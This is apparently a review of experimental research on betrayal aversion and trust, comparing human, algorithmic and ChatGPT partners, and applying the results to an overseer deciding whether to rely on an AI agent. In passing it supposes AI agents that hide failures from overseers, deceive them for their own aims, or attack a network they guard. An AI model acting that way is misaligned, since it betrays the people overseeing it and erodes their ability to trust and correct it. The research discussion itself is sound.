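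Fetchenhauer and Dunning do not deny that betrayal hurts, but they argue that a second feeling pushes people towards trusting. Once people have a particular partner, they are reluctant to signal that they distrust him, even when they are anonymous and avoiding the signal costs them money. In an earlier experiment, they found that over 60% of trustors handed over the money when they already had a partner, compared with only about 35% when the experimenters would assign one after they decided.

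We can add this motive to the arithmetic of the threshold. If betrayal costs *c* and showing distrust costs *d*, both in dollars, a trustor who is neutral about risk should trust at a probability of at least

(5 + *c* − *d*)/(10 + *c*).

If the trustor has neither feeling, this value is one half. It falls below one half when *d* is more than half of *c*. For example, a trustor who would be hurt by a betrayal as much as by losing $3 would still prefer the trustee to the lottery if refusing him felt like losing $2. The Cornell experiment measured the net effect of the two feelings, so it cannot show that one of them is absent.

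Their account may also explain why Bohnet and Zeckhauser found the opposite. Someone who names a MAP is setting terms for trusting anyone in the room, so she insults nobody in particular. By the same reasoning, an overseer who writes a general rule about when agents may work unsupervised could be stricter than one who decides whether a particular agent may.

Another possible explanation is that people trusted to avoid being selfish. A Cornell trustor who kept her $5 left her partner with nothing, while Bohnet and Zeckhauser's safe option gave both players 10. Fetchenhauer and Dunning respond with data from Bolton and Ockenfels, whose participants chose between a sure sum and an even bet. They took the bet about equally often whether the sure sum left another person with nothing (46%) or with the same amount as themselves (48%). An experiment by Mensching and colleagues addresses the concern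 that the Cornell lottery had no second person. In it, 57% of people trusted and 25% bet on a coin. When the coin also decided another person's payment, exactly as a trustee's choice would, 28% took the bet.

The largest test in this line of work, *The Relationship between Interpersonal Trust and Non-Social Risky Decisions* (Fetchenhauer, Ehlebracht and colleagues, 2019), also did not find that betrayal aversion guided participants' decisions. It varied the payoffs of trust games and lotteries in two laboratory studies with 839 participants. *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* (Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues, 2020) again compared the fear of betrayal with the unease of signalling distrust. A later chapter, *Trust versus Rationality* (Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer), describes trust in economic games as driven by a norm as well as by self-interest.

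Two other teams compared people with chance devices and also found no difference. Houser, Schunk and Winter (2010) used the older trust game, in which a trustor chooses how much to send. According to Li and colleagues, participants in that study treated human decisions and a computer's random ones alike. Breuer and Hüwe (2014) had the same participants send money to a trustee and place money on a bet with equal odds. The participants sent as much as they bet.

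### When the odds are unknown but equal

Telling people the odds turns the trust game into a decision under risk, which few people face with a real partner. In *Group identity and betrayal*, Polipciuc (2022) instead left the odds unknown but made them equal in both conditions. For her control condition, she adapted Aimone and Houser's method, in which a computer draws from real trustees' decisions, and she told participants where the odds came from. A second person also received money in both conditions.

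Polipciuc asked participants for their minimum acceptable probabilities (MAPs) and ran the experiment twice, seven months apart, with business and economics students from the same year. The safe option gave each player 10 lottery tickets. If the trustor chose to trust, both players got 15 tickets when the trustee shared, while the trustor got 5 and the trustee 25 when he did not. A trustor who cared only about their own expected number of tickets would therefore have a MAP of one half.

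In the first experiment, 41 trustors asked for a 61% chance on average, and 24 people in the control condition asked for 53%. This gap was weakly significant (*p* = 0.07), but it grew to about 15 points and became clearly significant in a comparison of people within the same session. In the second experiment, 46 trustors asked for 58% and 47 people in the control condition asked for 62%, so the gap disappeared and, if anything, reversed.

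The second experiment could have missed a real gap, but probably not one as large as Bohnet and colleagues found. The average betrayal aversion in their six countries would have raised the second control group's 62% by about 10 points, while the experiment's data fit poorly with a gap of more than about 6.

Polipciuc suggests that the second group may have thought more analytically. They had up to 40 minutes instead of 20, and students who had failed their exams, two of which were in statistics, were less likely to still be enrolled. However, calmer thinking about betrayal should have lowered the MAPs in the trust game, which hardly changed. The gap closed mainly because MAPs rose in the control condition.

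The first result also depends on excluding most of the first players. Polipciuc kept only the 65 out of 173 who had made at most a minor mistake on the comprehension questions. She kept 45% of the trustors but only 30% of the people in the control condition, so the remaining students may have differed between the two groups. With everyone included, the gap was in the same direction but not significant. In the second experiment, assistants explained each mistake in person until everybody understood the task, so she could keep all the participants. This makes the second experiment's null result more trustworthy than the first result, although the stakes were low in both experiments, with tickets that gave students only a 2% to 3% chance of winning a €100 voucher.

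Participants may have misunderstood other MAP experiments too. Polipciuc notes that in Quercia's 2016 study, at most 40% of first players answered similar questions correctly at the first attempt when they had to state a MAP directly. The gap still appeared when Quercia used an easier list of choices, so confusion alone does not explain it.

### Partners who cannot mean it

A third group of experimenters asks whether the gap depends on the trustee's intentions. If it does, that would favour betrayal aversion over a general wariness of human choices. Butler and Miller (2014), in *Social Risk*, describe an experiment with four conditions. Three bear on loss of control, and in the fourth the trustee picked an option without knowing that he was in a game. They divided 158 undergraduates at Bocconi University in Milan among the four conditions and paired them with eleven graduate students in another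 room.

MAPs in the fourth condition did not differ from those in the chance version. Betrayal aversion predicts this, since a person who does not know about the game can hardly betray anyone. The result also counts against the idea that people simply hate to let another human decide.

Beliefs could account for part of this pattern, though. A trustee who cannot tell the options apart will choose the sharing option about half the time. A trustor who realises this can expect better and more certain odds than one facing a stranger tempted by 22 euros. In Li and colleagues' example, such beliefs are enough to lower a MAP. Their averse trustor states 0.73 in the trust game and 0.39 in the chance version, but her best answer is about 0.27 if she expects each of eleven trustees to choose as if by tossing a coin. Such beliefs could even explain why people demanded less from a trustee with hidden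 labels than from a chance device, a finding that surprised Butler and Miller. They do not explain the fourth condition, where the trustee's choice is just as random but the MAP was not equally low. With about forty people in each condition, this one mismatch is not enough to rule out the explanation.

Humphrey and Mondorf (2021), in *Testing the causes of betrayal aversion*, address the same question by comparing the trust game with other games, including one in which the players try not to coordinate. According to Butler and Miller, their 2014 draft had attributed betrayal aversion to the loss of control rather than to intentions. Polipciuc and Martin Strobel changed the trustee's interests instead. In a companion paper that Polipciuc summarises, they found the usual gap in the trust game, but none when both players stood to gain from the same outcome and a bad choice by the second player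 would therefore not reveal a selfish motive. Because they told participants that the odds were equal in the two conditions, their experiment gives better evidence than Butler and Miller's that intentions matter.

### What separates the two sets of results

Polipciuc proposes that the results differ by study design. Most studies that make the odds equal across conditions, and tell participants so, find no significant role for betrayal aversion. Most studies that do find one use Bohnet and Zeckhauser's original design, which lets participants expect different odds from a stranger than from an envelope. The table also shows how participants expressed their willingness to trust.

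| Study | What people stated | Equal odds in both conditions? | Extra reluctance towards a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohnet and colleagues | Cutoff | No | Yes |
| Quercia | Choices from a list | No | Yes |
| Butler and Miller | Cutoff | No | Yes, if he can foresee the outcome |
| Aimone and Houser | Yes or no | Yes | Yes |
| Polipciuc, first experiment | Cutoff | Yes | Yes, weakly |
| Polipciuc, second experiment | Cutoff | Yes | No |
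| Fetchenhauer and Dunning | Yes or no | Yes, and known | No, the reverse at 46% |
| Breuer and Hüwe | Amount of money | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues | Side bets | Beliefs cancel out | No |

The pattern suggests that beliefs inflate the gap in the original design. They are unlikely to be its only source, because Aimone and Houser found a large effect with equal odds, and Polipciuc and Strobel did too, at least with the trust game. Equal odds also cannot explain why Polipciuc's two experiments had conflicting results, since she used the same control condition in both.

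The form of the question doesn't fully explain the results either. Fetchenhauer and Dunning's distinction between stating terms and answering a direct question fits most of them, but Aimone and Houser asked a direct question and still found reluctance. In their study, as in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's, the safe option split $10 equally, so trustors could refuse without leaving their partner with nothing. Payoffs may therefore explain the difference, although Fetchenhauer and Dunning reject that explanation. Refusing may feel worse when the other person gets nothing, and that feeling could hide an aversion to betrayal.

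A yes-or-no decision also reveals betrayal aversion only in people whose beliefs put them near their threshold for trusting. Someone who thinks that one stranger in ten will share would refuse even without betrayal aversion. *Decomposing Trust* (Engelmann, Friedrichsen and colleagues, 2023) compared a yes-or-no trust game with a series of control games, each of which removed one or more of the possible motives. Beliefs about the partner were a key driver of trust, and the other motives, including betrayal aversion, mattered only for people who were optimistic enough. Polipciuc, who had early results from the team, adds that betrayal aversion seemed to matter only at levels of optimism higher than people actually have. If that holds generally, people could dread betrayal and still trust strangers about as often as they would without the dread, because those who expect the worst would refuse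 anyway.

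## Can people feel betrayed by a machine?

Aversion to betrayal can make an overseer reluctant to rely on an AI agent only if she would see its misconduct as betrayal. In the formula for a trustor's threshold, (2 + *c*)/(7 + *c*), *c* is the harm a betrayal does her beyond the money she loses. In the American answers, *c* was about 3 when the other party was a person. If the overseer would lose only money when an AI agent pursued another aim, *c* would be 0, and she should rely on the agent at the neutral threshold of 2/7, even if she would hate being cheated by a colleague.

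### An adviser with a conflict of interest

The most direct test is the financial-market experiment in *Till Tech Do Us Part*. *A Jagged Little Pill* (Kormylo, 2023), the dissertation that article comes from, describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 275 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, who joined by video call. Each started with $5 and played 40 paid rounds. In each round, they either decided how much to put into a risky asset or let an adviser decide.

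Some participants got advice from a business student, who appeared on the call in professional dress, and the others got it from an algorithm. The advice was the same, because the student submitted the amounts that the algorithm had calculated. It was worth taking, since in a trial with volunteers the algorithm's rule earned 65% more than their own decisions.

After ten rounds, some participants read that the adviser had occasionally made accidental errors. Others read that the adviser had a conflict of interest. He earned more the more often he invested, and would sometimes deliberately over-invest when he was not confident about the market. Those in this second group who had an algorithm as their adviser read that designers build such algorithms to earn revenue in the same way. Both groups read that the problem had caused a small share of past losses. If participants only feared worse results,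 either notice should have discouraged them from using the adviser, but only the conflict of interest involved a betrayal. The table shows how often they used the adviser in the remaining 30 rounds.

| Notice | Human adviser | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 40.6% |
| Occasional errors | 45.2% | 48.9% |
| Conflict of interest | 29.1% | 46.2% |

The conflict of interest reduced use of the human adviser by 16 percentage points (*p* = 0.02), while the news of errors made no difference. Participants used the algorithm slightly more often after reading about its conflict of interest, but not significantly so. The effect of the conflict of interest differed significantly between the human adviser and the algorithm (*p* = 0.03).

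Avoiding the human adviser seems to have cost participants money. Those who read about his conflict of interest earned $2.15 less than the $10.29 that people earned with no notice, the 20% loss reported in the article, but the estimate is imprecise (*p* = 0.07). Participants who read about his errors also earned $1.50 less, although they used him as often as before, so chance may account for part of both losses.

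Kormylo had expected people to avoid the algorithm too, because earlier research had found that people apply social rules to computers even when they know computers have no feelings. He sees a slight sign of this in a brief dip in the algorithm's use just after the notice. But his own estimates for the first ten rounds after the notice imply that the conflict of interest lowered the algorithm's use by less than one percentage point, which is little evidence of even a temporary aversion.

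He then ran a shorter version with 123 students at Virginia Tech and a different human adviser. The laboratory there forbids researchers to deceive participants, so the students had more reason to believe what they read. The conflict of interest reduced use of the human adviser from 42% to 30%, though the drop was only weakly significant (*p* = 0.09). Use of the algorithm rose from about 30% to 38%, but again the rise was not significant. This version had no notice about errors, so it cannot separate a fear of betrayal from a fear of worse results.

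Other explanations are possible. The notices did not say how often the adviser would over-invest, and participants may have expected a person to give in to temptation more often than an algorithm. They had also met the student on the call, while the algorithm was only a moving graphic. Kormylo suggests that this contact may have led people to trust the student more and so to worry more about betrayal. An overseer who has exchanged messages with an AI agent for months may feel closer to it than these participants felt to the graphic.

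At the end of the experiment, participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that they would feel betrayed if they lost money after taking the adviser's help. With the human adviser, the average was 2.7 among people who had read no notice and 3.6 among those who had read about the conflict of interest. With the algorithm, the averages were 3.1 and 2.8. So without a notice, people said they would feel at least as betrayed by the algorithm as by the human. They probably meant that they would feel let down, because people who had learned that the algorithm had a reason to act against them did not agree more strongly.

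### Machines that copy people

In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025) had trustors play with either a human or a machine that made each choice with the same probability as humans did. They confirmed that replacing the human with the machine changed neither trustors' beliefs about what would happen nor their attitudes to ambiguity. Ambiguity attitudes affected whether people trusted, but even after controlling for these attitudes and for beliefs, people trusted the human less than the machine.

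This is good evidence that people mind being betrayed by another person, apart from the money they lose. Suppose a trustor faces Bohnet and Zeckhauser's payoffs and believes that 40% of trustees share. If *c*, the added loss she feels from betrayal, is 3 for a human and 0 for a machine, she needs at least a 50% chance of sharing to trust the human but only 29% to trust the machine. She therefore refuses the human and trusts the machine. If her beliefs and her attitude to ambiguity are the same in both cases, neither unknown odds nor pessimism can explain the difference.

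In Delle Foglie and colleagues' comparison, the machine could leave a trustor with as little money as a human could, but this put people off less. An overseer who felt the same way about an AI agent would rely on it more readily than on a person with the same record. The comparison can show only that people mind betrayal more when a human does it. They might still mind it somewhat from a machine, because a *c* of 4 for humans and 1 for machines would also produce a gap. The financial-market experiment helps to settle this because it compared an algorithm that had a conflict of interest with one that did not, and it found no sign of betrayal aversion.

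Delle Foglie and colleagues also filmed the trustors' faces and used FaceReader, a program that classifies emotions from facial expressions. While trustors were deciding, their faces showed more anger when the trustee was human. This suggests that people anticipate the hurt of a betrayal, which Bohnet and Zeckhauser's evidence from punishment could not show. The result does not prove that the anger made anyone refuse to trust.

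In an earlier experiment at Chapman University in California, people felt differently about humans and robots but trusted them equally. In *Trust in Humans and Robots*, Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018) used the older version of the trust game, in which investors send any part of $10 and the experimenters triple it. The "robot" was a program that returned an amount picked at random from what human trustees had returned after receiving the same sum, and investors knew this. In one version of the experiment, the robot's money went to nobody, and in another it went to a second participant who made no decisions.

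| Trustee | Investors | Average sent | Link between loss and anger | Link between gain and gratitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 85 | $6.01 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Robot | 71 | $6.11 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Robot that earned for a person | 73 | $6.18 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The last two columns show how strongly investors' emotions depended on how much money they got back, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Investors became angrier the more they lost, but losses affected their anger significantly less with robots than with humans. Gratitude also rose less steeply with gains from robots. Frustration depended on earnings about equally with both. Schniter and colleagues had predicted this, because they regard frustration as a reaction to missing a goal and anger as a reaction to someone who cares too little about one's welfare.

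However, the robots did make people somewhat angry. The link between loss and anger was weaker for a robot than for a human, but still statistically significant. An overseer whose agent ruined her records might therefore be somewhat angry at it, though probably less than at a colleague who did the same.

If people anticipate these feelings, they should have sent less to humans than to robots. Generosity could hide this effect, since money sent to a human benefits somebody and money sent to a robot usually does not. That problem goes away when the robot earns money for another participant, who then gains just as a human trustee would. Investors sent almost the same amount to these robots as to humans, so there is no sign of betrayal aversion even between people. However, the groups were small enough to miss a moderate effect, and the data are compatible with investors sending up to about $1.20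 less to humans.

Gratitude may also explain why people trust humans and robots equally. People may expect to feel more hurt when a human betrays their trust than when a robot does, but also more pleased when a human honours it. This pleasure, *h*, lowers the threshold for trusting. With Bohnet and Zeckhauser's payoffs, the threshold returns to 2/7 when *h* is two and a half times the hurt of betrayal, *c*. The emotions in the Chapman experiment fit this account, although investors reported them only afterwards and the experiment did not measure how much they were worth to investors.

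In another experiment, *AI与人谁更可信?* ("Which is more trustworthy, AI or a person?"), 148 people played repeated trust games with trustees labelled as human or AI. Before participants had any experience with a trustee, they invested similarly in both. Betrayal aversion could have affected neither decision or both equally, so this result is less informative about betrayal than an experiment that also measures emotions or varies the trustee's motives.

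### The computer as a neutral control

Many experiments on betrayal between people use a computer to show how people behave when nobody can betray them. Researchers then treat any extra reluctance to trust a human as betrayal aversion. This works only if people have no other reason to prefer the computer.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *On whom would I want to depend; humans or computers?*, Farjam (2019) found that participants preferred to depend on a computer rather than on other people, even when both gave exactly the same distribution of outcomes. The other people had made decisions about something morally neutral, without knowing that their choices would affect anybody else, so they had no opportunity to betray the participants.

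A dislike of depending on people can enter the threshold like the dislike of giving up control, as a cost *K* that a trustor pays whatever happens. With a betrayal cost *c* as well, her threshold is

(2 + *c* + *K*)/(7 + *c*).

Suppose a risk-neutral trustor has a threshold of 1/2 with a human and 2/7 with a computer. An experimenter who assumes *K* is 0 will calculate that *c* is 3. But if *K* is 1, *c* is only 1, and if *K* is 1.5, *c* is 0. A fairly small discomfort with depending on people could therefore look like a strong aversion to betrayal.

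This weakens the evidence from Aimone and Houser's experiment, in which trustors gambled more often when a computer drew from strangers' decisions, and from the brain-imaging study that followed it. Delle Foglie and colleagues also compared a human with a machine, so some of the gap they found may reflect a general preference for machines, though the anger they recorded suggests that betrayal played a part. Experiments that found no difference between people and computers become harder to reconcile with betrayal aversion, because if people already prefer the computer, a fear of betrayal should have made the gap even easier to find.

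The preference Farjam found may not be universal. In Li and colleagues' 2020 experiment, Rotterdam students were less averse to betting on a stranger's choice of snack than on a card from an unknown deck. They may have felt they knew something about snacks, whereas Farjam's participants faced the same distribution either way and could gain nothing from knowing people. Butler and Miller's participants demanded about the same odds from a trustee who did not know he was in a game as from a chance device. Participants may also feel differently about cards, marbles and computers, even though experimenters use all of them to represent chance.

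An experimenter can avoid the problem by keeping the same kind of agent and changing only its motives. Polipciuc and Strobel did this with human partners, who either gained from the trustor's loss or shared her interests. Kormylo did it with both humans and algorithms, and found that notices of a conflict of interest affected only the use of the human adviser. A general preference for algorithms cannot explain this result, because it would have raised their use with or without the conflict. People also showed little sign of such a preference before the notices, when they used the algorithm 57% of the time and the human adviser 56%.

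Comparing with a computer can also make the estimate of betrayal aversion too low. If people feel slightly betrayed by a program, as the anger towards robots might suggest, subtracting their behaviour towards the computer removes some of the betrayal aversion the experimenter wants to measure. The difference between how people behave towards a human and towards a computer is therefore hard to interpret without separate evidence about how they feel about computers.

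### Air bags that kill

Psychologists had found something like betrayal aversion towards objects long before anyone tested it with algorithms. Kormylo describes a 2003 study in which Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two air bags. With the first, a driver in a serious accident had a 2% chance of dying. With the second, the driver had a 1% chance of dying in the crash and a further 0.01% chance of being killed by the air bag itself. The second air bag nearly halved the total risk, but only 32.6% of people chose it. Koehler and Gershoff found similar results with smoke alarms and vaccines.

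This choice is justified only if a death caused by the air bag is more than 100 times as bad as an ordinary death in a crash. If it is *k* times as bad, the first air bag is better only when 2 is less than 1 + 0.01*k*. That would make betrayal far worse than it was in trust games, where it felt about as bad as losing a few extra dollars.

Overweighting of small probabilities may explain part of the result. Rank-dependent utility cannot explain the result if a person treats both ways of dying as the same outcome, because any rising curve gives 1.01% less weight than 2%. But people tend to give a rare event more weight on its own than as part of a larger event. On the usual curve for known probabilities, a 0.01% chance on its own has a weight of about 0.012, while going from a 1% to a 2% chance adds about 0.019. Weighting the air bag's failure separately would therefore account for more than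 half of the necessary effect, and *k* would need to be only about 1.6.

Even so, people seem to hate being harmed by something that should protect them. Koehler and Gershoff also found that people judged treason more severely when a soldier committed it than when someone in an unrelated job did, which suggests that a duty to protect makes a betrayal worse. Kormylo proposes that people might show no betrayal aversion toward an investment algorithm but some toward a machine responsible for their physical safety. If so, an overseer might react more strongly to an AI agent that guarded her company's network and then attacked it than to one that botched a database migration.

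People may also blame the maker rather than the product. They can feel betrayed by the company that sold them an air bag without thinking the air bag has intentions. Kormylo cites research on customers who punish firms with complaints and bad reviews. An overseer might feel betrayed by the company that developed her agent, or by the colleague who recommended it, and that could raise her threshold for relying on the agent even if she considered it only a tool. But the algorithm in the financial-market experiment also had a maker, and participants did not avoid it even though it was designed to put revenue ahead of their returns.

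### Does giving the machine an aim bring betrayal back?

The machines in most of these experiments had no aims that could conflict with a participant's. The robots in the Chapman experiment drew at random from past human decisions, and the machine in Delle Foglie and colleagues' experiment reproduced human behaviour. An AI agent that hides a failure from its overseer seems more like a dishonest colleague than like either of these machines. People might therefore feel betrayed by an AI if they believed it was pursuing its own goals.

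Kormylo's algorithm only partly tests whether people can feel betrayed by a machine. Participants read that it would intentionally over-invest to earn revenue, so they knew of both a motive and a deliberate act, yet they used it as often as people who had read nothing. But they may have attributed the motive to the designers and seen the algorithm as a rule that carried it out, whereas the worry about AI agents is that they may pursue aims no designer intended.

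In a larger experiment, reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Participants chatted with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and then played a trust game with it like the one the Chapman investors played. They could send it up to 100 points, which were worth real money. The researchers told everyone that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points and that nobody knew how it would decide.

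The experimenters varied how humanlike the chatbot was. The most humanlike version had a human name and picture, wrote informally, varied its speed and was warm and empathetic. The least humanlike version had a robot picture and wrote in a neutral, factual style. People rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points higher for humanlikeness on a five-point scale, but they entrusted almost exactly the same number of points to both. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference in points entrusted of more than a fifth of a standard deviation.

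People did not send less to the humanlike version, which suggests that a humanlike manner is not enough to make them fear betrayal by a selfish AI. But its friendliness could have made them expect a higher return, which would have cancelled out the fear. The humanlike design also did not change how conscious or intelligent people thought the chatbot was, so they may have found it more human in conversation without thinking it more capable of meaning them harm.

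A study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggests that people's answers about an AI's mind depend heavily on how they are asked. When asked directly, 75% of 1,100 people in ten countries rated the chatbot as conscious. But fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when they described in their own words what made it seem human or not. They wrote mostly about the flow of the conversation, how well the chatbot understood their perspective and how fast it replied. A high rating for consciousness is therefore weak evidence that someone would regard an AI's misconduct as betrayal.

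The average also combines countries where people responded differently. Brazilians reported more trust in a more humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in one with a humanlike appearance and style but little warmth. These comparisons involve about 100 people per version in each country and use the trust people reported rather than the points they sent. They do not show that Japanese participants feared betrayal, since those participants may just have found the chatbot inauthentic.

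In the experiment, humanlike design did not change trust in an AI with a stated selfish aim. The experiment can't show whether the aim itself lowers trust, because every participant heard that the AI wanted points for itself. Testing that would require a comparison group who believed the odds were the same but thought the AI had no such aim.

Research from 2026 addresses the question only indirectly. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), some participants in a group cooperation game had a teammate labelled as AI. They described it as trustworthy and fair, but more as a tool than a teammate, and most said they would not blame it for failures. If people do not hold an AI responsible, they are unlikely to feel betrayed by it. However, these participants thought the AI had helped their group, so they had little reason to blame it.

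*When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* found that people reacted differently when a human manager, rather than an AI, approved of refusing help to someone who had behaved badly. The paper suggests that people read the human's judgement as an endorsement of retaliation and the AI's as the impersonal application of a rule. That would explain why an AI's misconduct hurts less, but the study did not measure what intentions people inferred, and the paper offers this as only one possible explanation. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which people trusted less when they knew that an AI was deciding for their partner, but lower expectations could explain this as easily as a fear of betrayal.

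People may not have settled on one way of seeing AI. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) cites a distinction between reliance, which can rest on a record of regular behaviour, and trust, which often includes an expectation of goodwill. Someone who only relies on a machine can be disappointed when it fails, but she will feel betrayed only if she expected goodwill from it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that people's trust in AI concerns morality as well as performance and differs from one system to another. If they are right, some AI systems already invite the kind of trust that can be betrayed, and how people treat an algorithm that picks investments may be a poor guide to how they will treat those systems.

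The best estimate of *c* is therefore close to 0 for an algorithm that people regard as a tool, even one designed to serve someone else's interests. There is no estimate for an AI agent that deceives its overseer in pursuit of its own aim. If *c* were 1 for such an agent, the overseer's threshold in the database job would rise from 0.29 to 0.38, and she would still rely on an agent that did what she intended in 60% of comparable jobs. She would refuse that agent only if *c* exceeded 5.5, nearly twice the value implied by the American trustors' answers for betrayal by a person.

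## Pessimistic beliefs or attitudes: what lowers trust in AI

If a betrayal by an AI agent hurts an overseer only a little, her refusal to use an agent with a good record must have another explanation. She may expect it to do badly. Or she may dislike AI as a source of uncertainty, and prefer a bet on a colleague to a bet on the agent with the same chance of success. An experimenter has to measure beliefs and attitudes in the same people to tell these two explanations apart.

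### Betting on an analyst

*Trusting Human Versus Machine Predictions as a Decision Under Ambiguity*, a journal article listed by the business school INSEAD, describes an experiment on financial forecasts. The researchers measured participants' ambiguity attitudes towards a human analyst and one based on machine learning, and how accurate participants expected each to be.

Participants had similar attitudes toward ambiguity with the human and the machine analyst. They sought ambiguity and were insensitive to differences in likelihood. But they expected the machine to be more accurate, and this optimism predicted more trust in the machine than in the human. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that people are averse to AI as a source of uncertainty, at least when the AI only makes forecasts.

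It also found that more insensitive participants were less likely to act on their beliefs. Suppose two investors both think the human analyst has a 55% chance of being right and the machine a 75% chance. Both are slightly ambiguity-seeking, with an aversion index *b* of −0.06, but one has an insensitivity index *a* of 0.10 and the other 0.60. Their lines are *m* = 0.08 + 0.90*p* and *m* = 0.33 + 0.40*p*, which give these matching probabilities.

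| Bet | Belief | Investor with *a* = 0.10 | Investor with *a* = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human analyst is right | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.55 |
| The machine is right | 0.75 | 0.755 | 0.63 |

Both investors believe the machine is better by 20 points, but this belief raises the value of betting on it by 18 points for the first investor and only 8 for the second. If they can also bet on a lottery with a 65% chance of winning the same prize, the first bets on the machine and the second on the lottery. The second investor thinks as highly of this machine as the first does, though an observer might conclude from her choice that she distrusts machines.

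Insensitivity makes no difference if the investors can only choose between the two analysts. Each then picks the machine, because a rising curve never reverses the order of two likelihoods. Insensitivity matters when relying on the machine has a drawback, or when there is another option with its own odds. An overseer is usually in that position, since she can always check the work herself.

The result comes from comparing different people, so some other difference between sensitive and insensitive people could explain it. But Li and colleagues found the same pattern with human trustees in 2019, and Evans and Krueger (2017), in *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust*, produced a similar one by varying the information people had. The stated probability that a partner would reciprocate had a larger effect on decisions to trust when it was precise than when it was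 ambiguous. Vague odds thus seem to weaken the link between belief and trust, as the curve for unknown probabilities implies.

Insensitivity was higher among participants who knew more about finance, which fits poorly with the usual reading of the index as a failure to understand the uncertainty. The INSEAD article suggests that financially literate people perceive more ambiguity in how accurate a prediction will be. Someone who knows how badly analysts have done in the past may be less confident in her own estimate of an analyst's accuracy, and so act on it less. An overseer who knows a lot about AI systems could likewise be less confident in her estimates of them, although nobody seems to have measured this.

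People do not always expect more of a machine's forecasts, either. In four experiments with 3,600 Americans, Stradi and Verdickt (2024), in *Man vs. Machine*, found that investors changed their expectations less in response to an analyst's forecast when the analyst used AI. They attribute this to the forecasts' lower credibility. People with higher AI literacy responded more to AI forecasts. An analyst who uses AI is not quite the same as a machine-learning analyst, and people may wonder what the human analyst contributes. The two papers differ on which forecaster people believe, but in both, beliefs account for the difference in trust.

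### Letting ChatGPT play for somebody else

People's beliefs about AI look more pessimistic in games. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games online. In some rounds, ChatGPT decided for the other player, who still received the money. In most versions of the experiment, participants made two decisions in each game, one with a partner who made their own decision and one with a partner for whom ChatGPT decided.

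| Decision | Human decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: sends the money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: cooperates | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: picks the most popular option | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: amount offered, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. After the games, participants also rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, at 2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4, which is a small gap given the 12-point drop in trust. Dvorak and colleagues also report a drop in "belief in the kindness of the other player", but they calculated this index from choices in the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so it is not separate evidence of what people believed.

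The games differ in what could lower cooperation, so comparing them can narrow down the causes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 5 if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 8 and the cooperator got 1. Defecting earned a player more whatever the partner did, so a participant might defect because she expected ChatGPT to defect, or because she expected it to cooperate and wanted the 8.

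In the stag hunt, players got 8 each if both cooperated and 4 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, she got 1 and her partner got 5. A player who cares about money should therefore cooperate when she thinks her partner is at least 50% likely to do so, and she gains nothing by defecting against a partner who cooperates. The 6-point drop in this game suggests that players either thought ChatGPT less likely to cooperate or were reluctant to stake money on it even when they thought it equally likely to.

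The coordination game can separate pessimistic beliefs from ambiguity attitudes. Both players chose one of five planets, and each got 5 if they matched and 2 if they did not. Most people picked Earth. Choosing a planet is a bet that the partner will pick it too, and all five bets have the same prize and depend on the same partner. A participant should therefore pick the planet she thinks is most likely, whatever her attitude to ambiguity. This means ambiguity aversion and insensitivity cannot explain why fewer people picked Earth when ChatGPT made the other player's choice. They must have been less sure that it would pick Earth, or less interested in working out what it would do. They also had no reason to fear its motives, since both players gained from matching.

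In the trust game, participants returned less money when ChatGPT had made the decision to send it. Neither belief nor ambiguity can explain this, because participants named the amount they would return if their partner sent money, so they faced no uncertainty about the partner. They also said they cared less about equality when AI decided, although a person received the money either way. This weaker concern for equality may explain some of the drop in trust too, because the 2 units that a trustor sent became 6 for her partner, and a less generous trustor would send them less often.

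People expected less of ChatGPT, or at least found it harder to predict, but they were also less considerate towards the person it played for. Their pessimism was only partly accurate. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, but in the trust game it often returned little, and trustors lost money on average when it replaced the trustee at random. It also rarely picked Earth.

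Pessimistic beliefs do not easily explain the results of the version in which participants did not know whether their partner had handed his decision to ChatGPT. Participants expected others to delegate, and partners did so in 41% of decisions. If only low expectations of ChatGPT reduced trust, trust in an unknown partner should have been between the levels for a human and for ChatGPT in the table. But participants treated an unknown partner as they treated a human in every decision. This could happen if a participant's average expectation stayed just above her threshold for trusting, but that is unlikely to have been the case in every game. Participants who gave separate answers for a human and for ChatGPT may instead have thought about the difference mainly because the experiment asked for two answers.

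More than half of the time, participants also let ChatGPT decide for them whether to trust. Dvorak and colleagues point out that delegating spared participants from writing a justification, so they may have done it more to avoid effort than because they had confidence in ChatGPT.

### Why forecasts and games give different answers

An investor deciding whether to trust a forecasting machine is judging its ability, and most people know that computers are good with numbers. A wrong forecast doesn't benefit the machine unless someone has built in a conflict of interest. But a player deciding whether to trust ChatGPT has to predict what it will choose when its choice affects her. It may calculate well and still keep the money. A player who believes that ChatGPT is good at working out payoffs even has a reason to expect it to defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

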